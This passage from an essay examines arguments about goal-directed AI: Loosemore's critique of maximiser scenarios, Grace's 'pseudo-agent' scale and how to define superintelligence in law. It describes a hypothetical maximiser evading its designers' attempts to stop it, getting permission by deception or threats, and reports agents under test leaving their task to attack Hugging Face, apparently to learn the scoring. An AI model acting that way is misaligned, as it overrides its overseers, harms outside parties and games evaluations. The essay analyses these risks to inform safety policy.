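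Understanding what someone meant is different from wanting it. A tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended a law to do and use this knowledge to find a loophole. A paperclip maximiser could likewise use what it knew about its designers' intentions to anticipate and evade their attempts to stop it.

Loosemore's better argument is that a capable machine would know it can make mistakes, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would have strong evidence that something had gone wrong. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He doesn't believe an intelligent system could tolerate such a conflict between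 what it knew and what it did.

Whether there is a conflict depends on the machine's goal. If its goal is to give people what they want, and it concludes that they want dopamine drips, their protests show that it is wrong. Ignoring the protests would make it bad at reaching its goal, and Loosemore would be right to doubt that it could conquer the world.

If the machine's goal is to maximise dopamine in human brains, the protests are not evidence that it is wrong about dopamine. It can agree that its programmers made a mistake when they wrote the goal, and that its own reasoning is fallible. It might then check more carefully that its plans produce enough dopamine. Phrases like "programmed to maximise human happiness" could describe either machine, which may be why each side finds the other so obviously wrong.

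Loosemore also asks why engineers couldn't add code that makes the machine check with them before it acts. Yudkowsky thought such checks were a good idea but warned that a machine that tried to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain.

He is right about a rule that requires permission for every action, because that includes rewiring a brain. But Yudkowsky's machine had a different rule, which was to maximise satisfaction. So a check can work, but only if its designers write it as a limit on what the machine may do, rather than as another quantity to increase. They also have to define "permission" well enough that the machine can't get it by deceiving or threatening them.

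Loosemore expects a machine with an incoherent design to notice the problem and modify itself to be safe. He is more cautious in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of his paper on LessWrong, where he says the machine would become "less unstable, and (probably) safer". But greater stability needn't bring greater safety, because a machine torn between dopamine and its programmers' wishes could become more stable by dropping either one.

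He thinks these stories assume a machine that reasons in formal logic and stores its goals as explicit statements. Nobody has built a general intelligence of this kind, but about seven billion people have the kind of mind he prefers, in which decisions emerge from many weak influences acting at once. Today's neural networks are closer to this design than to the logical one. But some people understand what others want and hurt them anyway, so this design doesn't guarantee kindness.

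### Loosely goal-directed systems

Grace raises a different objection, that real systems may not pursue any goal as single-mindedly as the paperclip maximiser does. No physical system can always work out the best action, so she calls every real goal-directed system a "pseudo-agent" and thinks these systems vary in how closely they resemble a maximiser.

An ordinary thermostat is near one end of her scale. A more advanced one might also open and close the windows. A system near the other end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

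Grace thinks useful machines could stay well short of that end. She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house, but it wouldn't look for new and strange ways to do so, and it would have no tendency to turn itself into a maximiser. Companies might prefer such machines for the same reason employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unexpected ways.

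Grace also doubts that inconsistent machines would steadily become more consistent. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently, so it decides to like them equally. Its preferences are still circular. She doesn't know how common such failed repairs would be, but suspects that successful ones are more common.

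If Grace is right about what companies will want, fewer systems will meet the conditions for the paperclip outcome. But a system can be dangerous without being close to a perfect maximiser. Grace says that people may not be very far along her scale, yet are enough like maximisers to be alarming.

Loosely goal-directed systems can also find methods that nobody intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems left their assigned test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the research organisation METR, found that agents joined in despite recognising that this was outside their task, and that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents used a wider range of means, but this does not show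 whether they had revised any goal.

### Why the definition matters for a rule

A law against building superintelligence would leave out some of the most dangerous systems if it defined superintelligence by goal revision. The paperclip maximiser would be legal, because its reasoning never replaces its final goal. So would a machine whose only final goal was to increase its owner's profits, however capable it was of taking over other companies or governments. A firm could even avoid the law by making sure its machine never revised its final goal.

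The law might also ban machines that posed little danger. If its definition were based on goal revision alone, it would cover a program that could reconsider its aims but had no more power than an ordinary person. If the definition also required great competence, it would exclude this program, but the paperclip maximiser would still be legal.

Inspectors would also find the law hard to apply. After an attack by a machine, they would have to work out whether it had replaced its final goal, reinterpreted it or just found a new way to pursue it. The damage would be the same in each case. A rule based on what a system can do, and on whether people can stop it, would let inspectors act before they had answered that question.
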